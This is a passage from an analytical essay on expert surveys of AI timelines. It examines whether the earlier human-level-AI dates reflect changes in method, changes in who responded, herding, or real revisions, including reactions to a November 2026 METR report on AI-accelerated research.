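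Statisticians also recommend averaging the odds geometrically, which gives much more weight to extreme forecasts. A single answer of 0% or 100% can determine the whole result, so Adamczewski capped the extreme answers first. With caps of about 10% and 90%, he got roughly the same forecast as the original mean. In effect, the published method treats everyone who is more than 90% sure as if they were 90% sure, which he considers quite extreme.

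Nearly all of the 26-year difference between the table's 50% dates, 2047 and 2073, comes from pooling the HLMI and FAOL questions rather than from using the median. Adamczewski notes that when he keeps the two questions separate, his method gives 50% dates very similar to the published ones.

Adamczewski pools the HLMI and FAOL answers because he regards them as answers to two framings of one question, and because readers will remember a single date whatever analysts do. He checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for human-level AI, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. A critic could object that 2073 averages answers to two questions that people evidently understand differently. Adamczewski replies that the published dates already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, so anyone who rejects pooling on principle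 should reject those dates too.

He would prefer that people not quote a single year. Even in his pooled forecast, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

### Whether the fall survives

Adamczewski analysed only the 2023 answers, so his dates do not show whether his method would have produced a smaller shift from 2022. Other evidence is enough to answer much of that question.

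The best evidence is the 12.5-year fall in the average HLMI wait among fixed-probabilities respondents. Grace and colleagues compared the years these respondents gave for a 50% chance and left out the extreme answers, so neither the choice of curve nor a few replies of "never" can explain the fall. The median should show the same fall unless the change was confined to people far from the middle, but Grace and colleagues did not publish that comparison.

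They published no such test for the fixed-years half, but the other figures set a minimum for how much its wait for HLMI fell. The average of two groups' curves must cross 50% between the two groups' own dates. The combined wait was 37 years in 2022, and the fixed-years half gave later dates than the other half, so its own wait must have been more than 37 years. In 2023 the fixed-years half's wait was 34 years. Its wait therefore fell by more than three years, and its date moved at least two years earlier. The real fall was probably much larger. If the fixed-years wait exceeded the combined wait by the same proportion in both years, it was about 52 years in 2022 and fell by 18.

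Pooling HLMI and FAOL should not remove the shift either. Both forecasts reached 10% and 50% earlier in 2023 than in 2022, so a mixture with the same weights in both rounds would almost certainly do so too. A rough check is to replace the four published forecasts with constant-hazard curves that have the same median waits. The equally weighted average then reaches 50% in about 2090 for the 2022 round and 2068 for the 2023 round. The approximation is crude, since the second date is five years earlier than Adamczewski's 2073, but the 22-year fall is much larger than that discrepancy.

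The wording and the calculation therefore do not explain why the 2023 forecasts had earlier dates, but they greatly affect how many years the dates appear to have shifted, especially for FAOL.

The later fall in the FAOL date, from 2116 to 2098, may be partly due to a change in code. Adamczewski writes that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future rounds. His code, applied to the 2023 answers with the original method, gives 2110 for FAOL, six years earlier than the published date. If AI Impacts used his code for the 2024 answers, up to about a third of the 18-year fall could come from the change. The HLMI date is not affected, since the old and new code both give 2047.

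### A share of votes reported as a probability

The wording used to describe survey results can also mislead. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, gave its members three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and reduces years of research to days or weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, in which AI is useful but not transformative.

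However, LEAP had asked members to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. Critics pointed out that a scenario can be the closest match without coming true, and that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario would give the same answer, 30%, as someone who is 99% sure.

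Suppose an expert sees a 30% chance of a future in which 60% of the panel chooses the rapid scenario, and a 70% chance of one in which 10% does. Her expected share is

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%

but she gives a 30% chance that a majority will choose it. Her probability that everything in the scenario will happen could be much lower, perhaps 5%. The same answer of 25% could also come from someone who is certain that exactly a quarter of the panel will choose it.

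The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report, which now describes 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The dispute does not affect the shift to earlier dates in ESPAI, since LEAP began only in 2025. But adding the 23% as originally reported to a series of ESPAI probabilities would mean comparing predictions about AI with an estimate of how panelists would answer.

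## Whether the same people changed their minds

A survey's average can move a long way even if no respondent changes their forecast. Suppose a first round has ten researchers, of whom six expect HLMI in 2070 and four expect it in 2045. Their average is 2060. A year later all ten give the same dates, but ten new people have joined them, all of whom expect HLMI in 2034. The average of the twenty is 2047, which is thirteen years earlier and about as far as the ESPAI date moved between 2022 and 2023.

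The newcomers in this example make up half of the second sample and expect HLMI 26 years sooner than the others. A smaller group of newcomers would have to differ more. If they made up only a quarter of the sample, they would have to expect HLMI 52 years sooner than the rest. Their forecast would then be 2008, which is impossible because they answered in 2023.

ESPAI has never followed a fixed group of respondents. Grace and colleagues compare the rounds as separate samples, so their tests show that the typical answer changed, but not whether any one person's did.

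### Invitations, payments and replies

The biggest change came in 2023, when AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six. After that year's pilot, it also offered every researcher $50 or an equal donation to charity. Grace and colleagues expected payment to attract a broad range of researchers regardless of their opinions. But $50 for about a quarter of an hour is presumably worth more to a doctoral student than to the head of a laboratory.

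Even with the reward, the response rate fell from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, to 10% in 2024. These rates are not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but it also found that response rates fall as the number of invitations rises, and that the expected rate for a survey with over 20,000 invitations is around 10%.

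If the 2023 respondents were the same kinds of people as in 2022, minus a group that stopped replying, the fall in the response rate from 17% to 15% means that about 12% of potential respondents dropped out. For their absence alone to bring the average forecast thirteen years earlier, they would have to expect HLMI about 110 years later than everyone else.

The same calculation is less reassuring for 2024. A fall in the response rate from 15% to 10% removes a third of the potential respondents. If they expected HLMI just 15 years later than the rest, their absence would explain the whole five-year fall in the date. Neither figure is a strict limit, because the mix of respondents can change even when the response rate doesn't.

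The screening in the 2024 round could matter too, because it removed people AI Impacts had invited by mistake, who made up 23% of the replies. Grace and colleagues do not list any such exclusion for 2023. If the 2023 sample contained the same proportion of these people, removing them would produce the five-year fall only if they expected HLMI about 22 years later than the intended respondents did. That is twice the gap between respondents educated in Asia and everyone else.

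Grace and colleagues also report that 95% of respondents finished the survey in 2023, compared with 73% in 2022. This would distort the comparison if those who quit had unusual views about timing and left before giving them. Most seem to have left after answering the timing questions, since the team had usable HLMI or FAOL answers from about 90% of respondents in both years (663 of 738 in 2022 and 2,488 of 2,778 in 2023).

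### Authors at the two original venues

AI Impacts can check the effect of the new venues directly, because it knows where the 2023 respondents had published. About 58% had a paper at NeurIPS or ICML, the two venues it had used before. To produce a thirteen-year shift, the other 42% would have to expect HLMI about 31 years sooner than the NeurIPS and ICML group. Grace and colleagues found a difference of 0.25 years, which moves the combined date by little more than a month, so the fall is almost the same among NeurIPS and ICML authors alone.

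The comparison is also a rough check on specialty, since AAAI and IJCAI, two of the added conferences, cover a wider range of AI topics. The two sets of authors differed by less than 0.6 years on 35 of the 38 milestones compared. The exceptions were telephone banking (1.3 years), beating professional testers at every Atari game (4.5 years) and FAOL (6.3 years). Even the FAOL difference could account for less than three years of that milestone's 48-year fall. But venue is a crude stand-in for specialty, and this comparison could miss a difference between, say, robotics and language researchers.

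Turnover within the original venues is harder to check. The 2022 survey went to people who had published in 2021, and the 2023 survey went to people who had published in 2022, some of whom were new to the field. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years. If people had entered at a steady rate, about 12% of the sample would have arrived in the fourteen months between the surveys. To explain the shift, these newcomers would have to expect HLMI more than a century earlier than their colleagues did. Even if faster growth in the field had made 30% of respondents new, the newcomers would have to put HLMI in 2017, 43 years before the old date of 2060.

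### Region, career stage and employer

The largest measured difference between groups is regional. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. They made up 624 of the 1,609 people (39%) in Grace and colleagues' regional comparison. Adding that share to a sample that had no such respondents would bring the date forward by about 4.3 years. The 2022 sample already had some, since its answers also show a significant regional difference, so the change in regional mix had a smaller effect than that.

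This estimate relies on the size of the gap in 2023, and the gap used to be wider. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported that in 2016 the Asian group expected HLMI in 30 years and the North American group in 74. The wider the gap, the smaller the change in the mix that would produce a thirteen-year shift:

| Gap between two groups' dates | Share of the sample that would have to move from the later group to the earlier one |
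|---|---|
| 11 years | More than 100%, which is impossible |
| 20 years | 65% |
| 30 years | 43% |
| 44 years | 30% |

If the gap between North American and Asian forecasts was the same as in 2016, a shift of 30 percentage points in the share of respondents from North America to Asia would be enough to explain the shorter forecasts. The added venues can't have caused a shift that mattered, since their authors gave nearly the same HLMI date as the others. It would have to have happened among NeurIPS and ICML authors from one year to the next, which is hard to believe.

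There is less evidence on career stage. Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on the forecast HLMI date, but they tested each on just over 200 people, split into four groups of between 36 and 65. Individual forecasts vary so much that the forecasts of groups this size could differ by several years without the difference being statistically significant.

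Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 people who replied in 2023 and 589 who did not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not. Women were 66% as common, though they made up only about a tenth of each group. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. Most of the characteristics they examined had no significant association with respondents' answers about HLMI.

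A hypothetical example shows roughly how much the shortage of industry researchers could matter. If 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, about 18% of respondents and 28% of everyone invited would too. If industry researchers also expected HLMI ten years sooner than academics, a representative sample would give a date about one year earlier than the published one. A bias of that size could hardly produce much of the shift, even if it had been absent in 2022, and it would have pushed the 2023 date later.

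The team behind the 2024 round suspects that it included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which could matter more. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives some reason to think that these researchers hold different views. It reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive.

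Those interviews did not measure HLMI dates, and 25 people are too few to estimate a gap between company researchers and others. But if company researchers do expect HLMI sooner, and they made up a smaller share of the sample in 2024 than in 2023, the forecast would have moved earlier by more than five years with an unchanged mix of researchers.

### Whether interest in AI risk drew people in

People who reply may also differ in their opinions from people who don't, and this can't be checked in public records. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and that they would probably have given different answers. The publicity of 2023 could have strengthened this bias, because a researcher alarmed by ChatGPT that spring had more reason to spend fifteen minutes on a survey about the future of AI in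 October than she would have had a year earlier.

Besides citing the vague invitation, AI Impacts points out that only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. It concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much. A similar argument applies to the HLMI date. Even if the 2022 survey had included nobody like the 7.6% who had thought a great deal about timing, that group would have to expect HLMI about 170 years sooner than everyone else to cause the whole shift.

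A milder and more widespread interest is harder to rule out. AI Impacts found that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence that people strongly worried about AI did not produce the survey's risk figures, but it is weaker evidence about dates, because a person can expect HLMI soon without fearing it.

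### People who answered more than once

All of these checks are indirect. Surveying the same people again directly separates changes of mind from changes in who responded, and Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019. Their main sample was researchers who published at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018, and Grace and colleagues report that 524 of the 2,652 invited took part. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people from the first ESPAI round. In 2016, this smaller group's aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062. In 2019, the same people's forecast moved that date to 2076.

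The returning respondents gave forecasts fourteen years later than they had before, though the change was not statistically significant, probably because there were so few of them. Researchers contacted for the first time held views similar to those of the 2016 respondents. If both results are accurate, the returning respondents grew more cautious while the newcomers kept the average about the same, but chance is an equally good explanation.

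The result gives no sign that ESPAI's original respondents had begun to move their forecasts earlier by late 2019. This fits the survey's series, in which the HLMI date hardly moved until after the summer of 2022. But the re-contact came three years before ChatGPT, so it can't show how the same people reacted to the systems that preceded the large fall in that date.

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, will be better at detecting individual changes from now on. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes monthly surveys of experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. As long as few members leave, a change in the panel's forecast has to come from people changing their minds. LEAP's experts and superforecasters updated their timelines in 2026.

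Those updates can't explain a shift that had ended before the panel began in 2025. They also don't show whether ESPAI respondents revised their forecasts, because an economist on the panel may react to a new system quite differently from an AI researcher.

### How much of the shift composition explains

Changes in who responded probably account for no more than a year or two of the thirteen-year fall between 2022 and 2023. The added venues explain about a month. The regional mix could explain four years only if nobody educated in Asia had answered in 2022, and some had. A hidden difference in enthusiasm between the two groups could add something, but it would have to be enormous to account for most of a fall that size in fourteen months. Most of the fall must therefore come from the same kinds of researchers giving earlier dates, and the simplest explanation is that many individuals changed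 their minds.

The case is weaker for the five-year fall between 2023 and 2024. The response rate dropped by a third and the team screened out many replies, so a moderate difference between the people who left the sample and those who stayed could account for much of the fall. The probable shortage of company researchers would have made the fall look smaller. Without a comparison of the two samples like the one Grace and colleagues made for the venues, the direction of the change seems fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain.

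Turnover had much more time to change the pool of respondents over the full eight years. At least half of the 2023 respondents had entered their area since about 2018, and they may have learned to expect faster progress from the start. But new people also joined the field between 2016 and 2022, when the HLMI date moved by only a year or two. For the composition explanation to hold, the forecasts of researchers already in the field must have moved later over those six years, hiding the effect of the newcomers. The small group in Zhang and colleagues' survey provides some evidence of this, but far too little to establish it.

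No re-survey of the people who answered ESPAI in 2022 has tested whether they changed their minds. Many researchers have taken the survey more than once, but their answers are often not comparable because the software reassigns questions each time. A returning respondent had about a 62% chance of giving a usable HLMI answer in each round and a 50% chance of getting the same framing again, so fewer than one in five would have answered the HLMI question in the same form both times. For a re-survey, AI Impacts would have to give each person the same version as before and link the answers without breaking its promise to anonymise the results.

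If individual revisions had a standard deviation of 40 years, which is a guess, surveying 150 of the same people again would be enough to estimate the average revision to within about six years either way. That would easily distinguish a thirteen-year shift from no change. The individual answers would also show whether most researchers had changed their forecasts a little or a few had changed theirs a lot. People who agree to answer twice may be unusually interested in the subject, so the team would need to check whether their 2022 forecasts resembled those of the people who declined.

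## Whether forecasters judged separately or followed one another

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved earlier, and most of that shift seems to come from researchers changing their minds. They may have done so separately or because others had changed theirs.

Suppose three researchers each move their HLMI forecast ten years earlier in the spring of 2023. The first has spent a week testing GPT-4 on problems from her own work. The second hasn't used it, but a colleague whose judgement he trusts has tested it thoroughly and told him what she found. The third has noticed that people in the field now name earlier dates, and he doesn't want to seem out of touch.

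The first researcher relied on her own evidence, and if thousands like her did the same, that would be common exposure. The second deferred to someone better informed, which is usually sensible. Only the third was herding, but all three would give ESPAI the same answer.

Even when it is sensible for the second researcher to defer to his colleague, a survey that includes them both contains the same judgement twice, which can mislead readers.

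The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people name their source when they give a date for advanced AI. In one of its examples, a person adopts Ajeya Cotra's date because she seems to have thought about it most. In another, a person spends half an hour putting his own numbers into Cotra's model, which estimates how much computing power advanced AI needs by comparison with the human brain.

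The second person's forecast is less independent than it sounds. In the comments, one reader argued that the same method would have overestimated the computing power needed for machine vision or language many times over. Another defended the model but agreed that its estimates were far too high. If these readers are right, everyone who used the model erred in the same direction, however carefully they chose their numbers.

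### How an information cascade starts

Sensible people can end up following others and ignoring their own evidence when they act one after another and see what earlier people did but not why. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed this in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

Suppose researchers take turns announcing whether they expect HLMI before 2050. At the start, yes and no are equally likely. Each researcher has private evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time.

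1. The first researcher has nothing else to go on, so she follows her evidence. Say that it points to yes.
2. The second can tell what the first one's evidence was. If his own also points to yes, he says yes. If it points to no, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Say that he too announces yes.
3. The third has evidence for no. The first announcement multiplies the odds of yes by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4). The second multiplies them by only about 1.14, because it may have come from a coin toss. Her own evidence multiplies them by 0.67. The result is about 1.14 to 1 in favour of yes, so she says yes.
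4. The fourth knows that the third would have said yes whatever her evidence was. He learns nothing from her, so he is in the same position as she was and also says yes, as does everyone after him.

From the third person on, the announcements contain no new information, so even agreement among a hundred researchers rests on the evidence of the first two. With these numbers, the cascade settles on the right answer about 63% of the time, only slightly better than one person's private evidence. If 101 researchers had instead voted in secret, each following their own evidence, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

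Cascades are also fragile. In the example, suppose one public finding points to no and is no stronger than one person's private evidence. That is enough to make the next researcher follow her own evidence again. A group in a cascade can therefore hold one view for a long time and then change it suddenly.

The model doesn't fit ESPAI closely. Respondents in a round don't answer one after another in view of the others, and they give probabilities and years, which contain more information than a yes or a no. The model fits public debate better, where people often announce a date without giving their reasons.

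In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people see each other's estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as what Switzerland's population density is, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered each question five times. Between attempts, some groups saw no one else's estimates, some saw the group's average, and some saw every individual estimate.

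In the groups where students saw other people's estimates, the estimates became much more similar, but their average got hardly any closer to the truth. The true answer also fell near the edge of the group's estimates, or outside them, more often. The students still became more confident. However, they exchanged only numbers, while AI researchers also exchange reasons and test results, which can make a group's estimates more accurate as well as more similar.

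### How many judgments a survey contains

Statisticians can express the cost of shared errors as a number. Let n be the number of forecasters and σ the standard deviation of their individual errors. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average forecast's error is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

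With m fully independent forecasters, it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgments:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

ESPAI had 2,778 respondents in 2023. With a correlation of 0.1 between their forecasts, they provide about as much information as ten independent forecasters (2,778 / 278.7). The table compares this with the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents.

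| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 738 respondents | Effective number, 2,778 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 0.001 | 425 | 736 |
| 0.01 | 88 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A larger survey doesn't fix this because averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs from person to person. Suppose individual errors have a standard deviation of 30 years. If they were unrelated, the average of 2,778 forecasts would have a standard error of about seven months. If the correlation between any two people's errors were 0.1, the standard error would be nine and a half years, and almost the same with a million respondents. The effective number of independent forecasts can never exceed 1/r, where r is that correlation, so here the limit is 10.

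Adding people whose errors have other causes helps much more. A second group with the same internal correlation, but with errors unrelated to the first group's, would raise the effective number from ten to twenty.

Groups of forecasters who judge independently are hard to find, even among those who use different methods. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* compares Cotra's model with one from Epoch AI, which estimates how much computing power an AI system would need to write scientific papers indistinguishable from human ones. The two models have very different starting points, and their 50% dates are about twenty years apart. Yet both assume that more computing power will keep making AI more capable, and both dates are too early if that assumption is wrong.

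The correlation between forecasters' errors on HLMI is unknown because none of the forecasts has resolved, but it is probably well above zero. In 2023, the two question framings gave dates 17 years apart, so at least one of the two halves of the sample was off by more than eight years as a group, and surveying more researchers would not have changed that.

The formula measures how accurate the average forecast is likely to be, not how many people changed their minds. Thousands of researchers could sincerely move their dates and still have a correlation of 0.1. But with that correlation, their agreement is much weaker evidence about when HLMI will arrive than their number suggests.

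### Private answers and public medians

ESPAI respondents answer privately, while Metaculus shows its users the community's median forecast. If a large shift required seeing other people's forecasts, Metaculus forecasts should have moved far more than ESPAI forecasts.

According to Convergence Analysis, the Metaculus date for AGI moved from 2041 to 2031 in the year to February 2024. The ESPAI date moved by slightly more in fourteen months, although the survey didn't show respondents the group's view. The comparison is rough because the two groups were forecasting different events over slightly different periods. Still, copying a median displayed in the survey can't explain the ESPAI shift.

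ESPAI respondents could have looked up a date elsewhere. If they would otherwise have kept to 2060, and Metaculus stood at about 2036 in October 2023 (halfway between its two February readings), more than half of them would have had to copy the Metaculus date to bring the average date to 2047. The median answer would then have been about 13 years, but it was 20 years in the half of the survey that used fixed probabilities.

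Respondents also didn't think of themselves as following the field. More than half of those asked in 2023 said their view of HLMI's timing differed at least moderately from the typical researcher's. This is only mild evidence that they judged separately, because people don't always notice what has influenced them.

Respondents who answered privately were still exposed to the same public events. Both groups could use ChatGPT and GPT-4 and read two open letters published in 2023. The first, in March, called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The second, in May, compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

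In the same year, two of the most cited researchers in the field also publicly shortened their forecasts. Convergence Analysis reports that Yoshua Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries, but was now 90% confident that it would take 5 to 20 years. Geoffrey Hinton had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, but now said it might take 20 years or less. An ESPAI respondent who had never thought much about timing could reasonably have given weight to either forecast. If many did, the survey partly counted Bengio's and Hinton's judgments repeatedly.

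### When the dates moved

The HLMI date hardly moved after GPT-3, then moved by twelve or thirteen years in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT.

Researchers trying the models themselves could explain this timing. At first, people had to join a waiting list to use GPT-3, and trying it took some programming. ChatGPT was a free website, and GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3. A researcher in robotics or computer vision may have used a strong language model for the first time in December 2022.

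Publicity could explain the change in forecasts just as well, since newspapers wrote far more about ChatGPT than about GPT-3. The response to GPT-3 slightly favours this explanation. The GPT-3 paper won a best-paper award in 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the survey's two original venues. Researchers hardly changed their forecasts after their own conference gave them a detailed account of GPT-3's abilities, but they changed them a great deal once AI was widely discussed.

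More frequent surveys might not have separated GPT-4's effect on forecasts from that of the first open letter. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the letter followed eight days later, so even a monthly ESPAI could not have measured the two effects separately.

Metaculus forecasters could revise their dates on any day, but their record doesn't settle whether they judged separately or followed one another. In February 2023, more than two months after ChatGPT's release, their forecast was still as late as 2041. It fell by ten years over the following year, which included GPT-4, both letters and most of the political attention. Either Metaculus users had already reacted to ChatGPT by moving to 2041 from some later date, or ChatGPT alone did not convince them to move their forecast earlier.

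### Which opinions moved

The tasks whose dates moved most give better evidence. If respondents had just absorbed general excitement about AI, their dates should have moved earlier for every task, or at least for the achievements people were discussing.

Grace and colleagues rank 31 of the nearer tasks by how much earlier their forecast dates became between 2022 and 2023. Eight of the ten largest shifts were for producing text, code or mathematical proofs. Only one of the ten smallest was for such a task, the high-school history essay, and most of the others were for games or physical tasks. By October 2023, AI had improved much more at writing than at handling objects, so the ranking is roughly what one would expect if forecasters were judging real systems.

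The second-largest fall was for translating a newly discovered language. Hardly anyone discusses that milestone in public, so respondents had no well-known date to copy. They more likely based their forecasts on what language models could already do.

The pattern isn't perfect, since the forecast for proving publishable theorems did not move earlier in the fixed-probabilities half. AI news in 2023 was also mostly about chatbots, so someone who knew AI only from newspapers might have made the same changes, moving their forecasts for writing earlier and keeping their forecast for laundry the same.

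Respondents' opinions about danger distinguish the two explanations more clearly. The two open letters were about both the speed of AI progress and its risks. If respondents had been taking their views from the public debate, they should have both become more worried and expected HLMI sooner.

Grace and colleagues found no such rise. The mean probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. The share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more was 68% in one round and 70% in the next.

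In 2023, 55% of the researchers asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, down from 59% a year earlier. Only 5% said that much slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, although the first letter had called for a halt to training the most advanced systems. The researchers had evidently not adopted the letters' conclusions wholesale.

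Opinions about what would follow HLMI also changed little. In both rounds, the median respondent saw about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. According to this argument, AI that does nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. People who expect advanced AI very soon often make this argument, so if respondents had been copying them, the median estimate might have risen.

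A change in the sample could account for some of this. More than a quarter of the 2022 respondents left before the end of the survey, and those who stayed may have been more worried about AI than the rest. But this dropout could hardly have hidden a large rise in concern. Respondents seem to have accepted that AI was moving faster without accepting much else that AI's best-known critics were saying.

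### Whether disagreement narrowed

Herding should also bring forecasts closer together, as it did among the students in Zurich. The confidence band around the ESPAI forecast narrowed between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample.

The survey team did not publish a measure of spread that readers could compare between the two rounds. In the fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 survey, the 85th-percentile wait for HLMI was about seven times the 15th-percentile wait. Anyone could calculate the same ratio for 2022 from the team's public anonymised data. The ratio is a better test than the difference in years, because a general fall in waiting times would shrink the difference even if people still disagreed as much as before.

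Other groups disagreed just as persistently. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, while domain experts gave 46%. The organisers had wanted participants to persuade one another. According to Convergence Analysis, a follow-up study didn't bring the two groups closer on the risks of AI either.

This makes widespread copying of one date unlikely, but people can also follow different leaders. If ten close-knit groups each settled on a different date, their forecasts would look like disagreement among people who had judged separately.

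A wide spread of forecasts doesn't show that their errors are independent. If the correlation between people's errors were 0.1, nine-tenths of the variation would be individual, so their answers would look almost as scattered as if they shared nothing. But the whole sample would be only as informative as ten independent forecasters. A narrowing spread can reveal that people are copying each other's numbers, but not that nearly everyone holds the same mistaken assumption.

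The evidence is therefore against herding in the strict sense as the main cause of the 2023 shift. Common exposure explains the shift much better, and the pattern of tasks and opinions suggests that respondents were reacting to AI systems more than to headlines. Some respondents surely deferred to Bengio, Hinton or a colleague, but ESPAI has never included a question about how people arrived at their dates.

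### The METR report of November 2026

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their forecast dates earlier within weeks of one another, in response to findings METR published on 5 November about how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI itself. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

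Readers could not check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on missing data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He called the details commercially sensitive and said they might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

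The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, then moved its dates for automated AI research earlier and called METR's report the single biggest source for the change. Others made similar revisions. These revisions had a shared source, since all the forecasters had read the same report. But they couldn't examine the data, so they also had to defer to METR's judgement.

Forecasters had good reasons to defer to METR. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent eleven weeks on the project, saw scores for unreleased models and conducted about fifteen interviews with key staff. The team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its conclusion went against its earlier view. But METR's access depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and one co-author received and declined a job offer from the company during the project. METR also reported that its understanding of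 what might slow progress had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Even if the forecasters had good reason to defer, their revisions are not several separate pieces of evidence. Suppose METR's findings are twice as likely if AI research is accelerating sharply as if it is not, and five forecasters announce earlier dates after reading them. A reader who starts from even odds and counts each announcement as separate evidence will double the odds five times, reaching 32 to 1, or about 97%. If the five added nothing of their own, the odds should be only 2 to 1, or about 67%.

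The forecasters also belong to a small community. Mother Jones quotes three of the most alarmed, and two of them, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other. Cotra works at METR, and the imaginary forecaster in the forum post adopts her predicted date. These ties don't make their reasoning wrong, but they make any errors less likely to be independent.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the reaction to the report more surprising than the report itself. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing this pace for some time. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5. In his view, anyone who made a large revision in November was correcting an earlier mistake.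 He made only a minor revision himself, because he had already made the major ones.

In a later post, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the new forecasts but worried that some people were now overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

Some of the public evidence existed months before. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Research output doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to code, but if the code was as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

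Revenue was harder to interpret. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times so far in 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since it was growing much faster than OpenAI. Todd considered it crucial whether Anthropic could keep growing that fast once it earned most of the revenue.

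People had reasonable grounds to wait for METR. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it an interest in reporting rapid progress, so it was sensible to discount its claims until outsiders had examined its data. The public material was also incomplete. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

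If forecasters had kept their old dates mainly because their peers did, one credible public finding could have broken that cascade and moved them all at once. New evidence that reaches everyone on the same day has the same effect, so the two cases are hard to distinguish from outside. Kwa and Mowshowitz had argued for a faster pace before November, so at least some people in this community were not waiting for the others to change their views.

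Agreement was also far from complete afterwards. Naam used internal OpenAI and Google data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the leading forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI published its own study soon after METR's. Mother Jones reports that, on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, though its researchers considered AI assistance quite valuable.

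OpenAI's result also has problems, since the company was studying itself. But it comes from different data about a different company, so its errors are less likely to match METR's. It therefore adds more evidence about how fast AI research is accelerating than another forecaster's reaction to the METR report would.

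## What past revisions imply about the next forecast

ESPAI's HLMI date has moved earlier in every round since 2016. That trend alone doesn't mean the next round will move it earlier again, because a researcher who already expects to give an earlier date next year has a reason to give it today.

### Why nobody can plan to change their mind

Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2047. Within a year, AI systems will either pass or fail some difficult test. She puts the chance of a pass at 60% if HLMI is coming by 2047 and at 30% if it isn't. Her overall chance of a pass is

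(1/3 × 0.6) + (2/3 × 0.3) = 0.4

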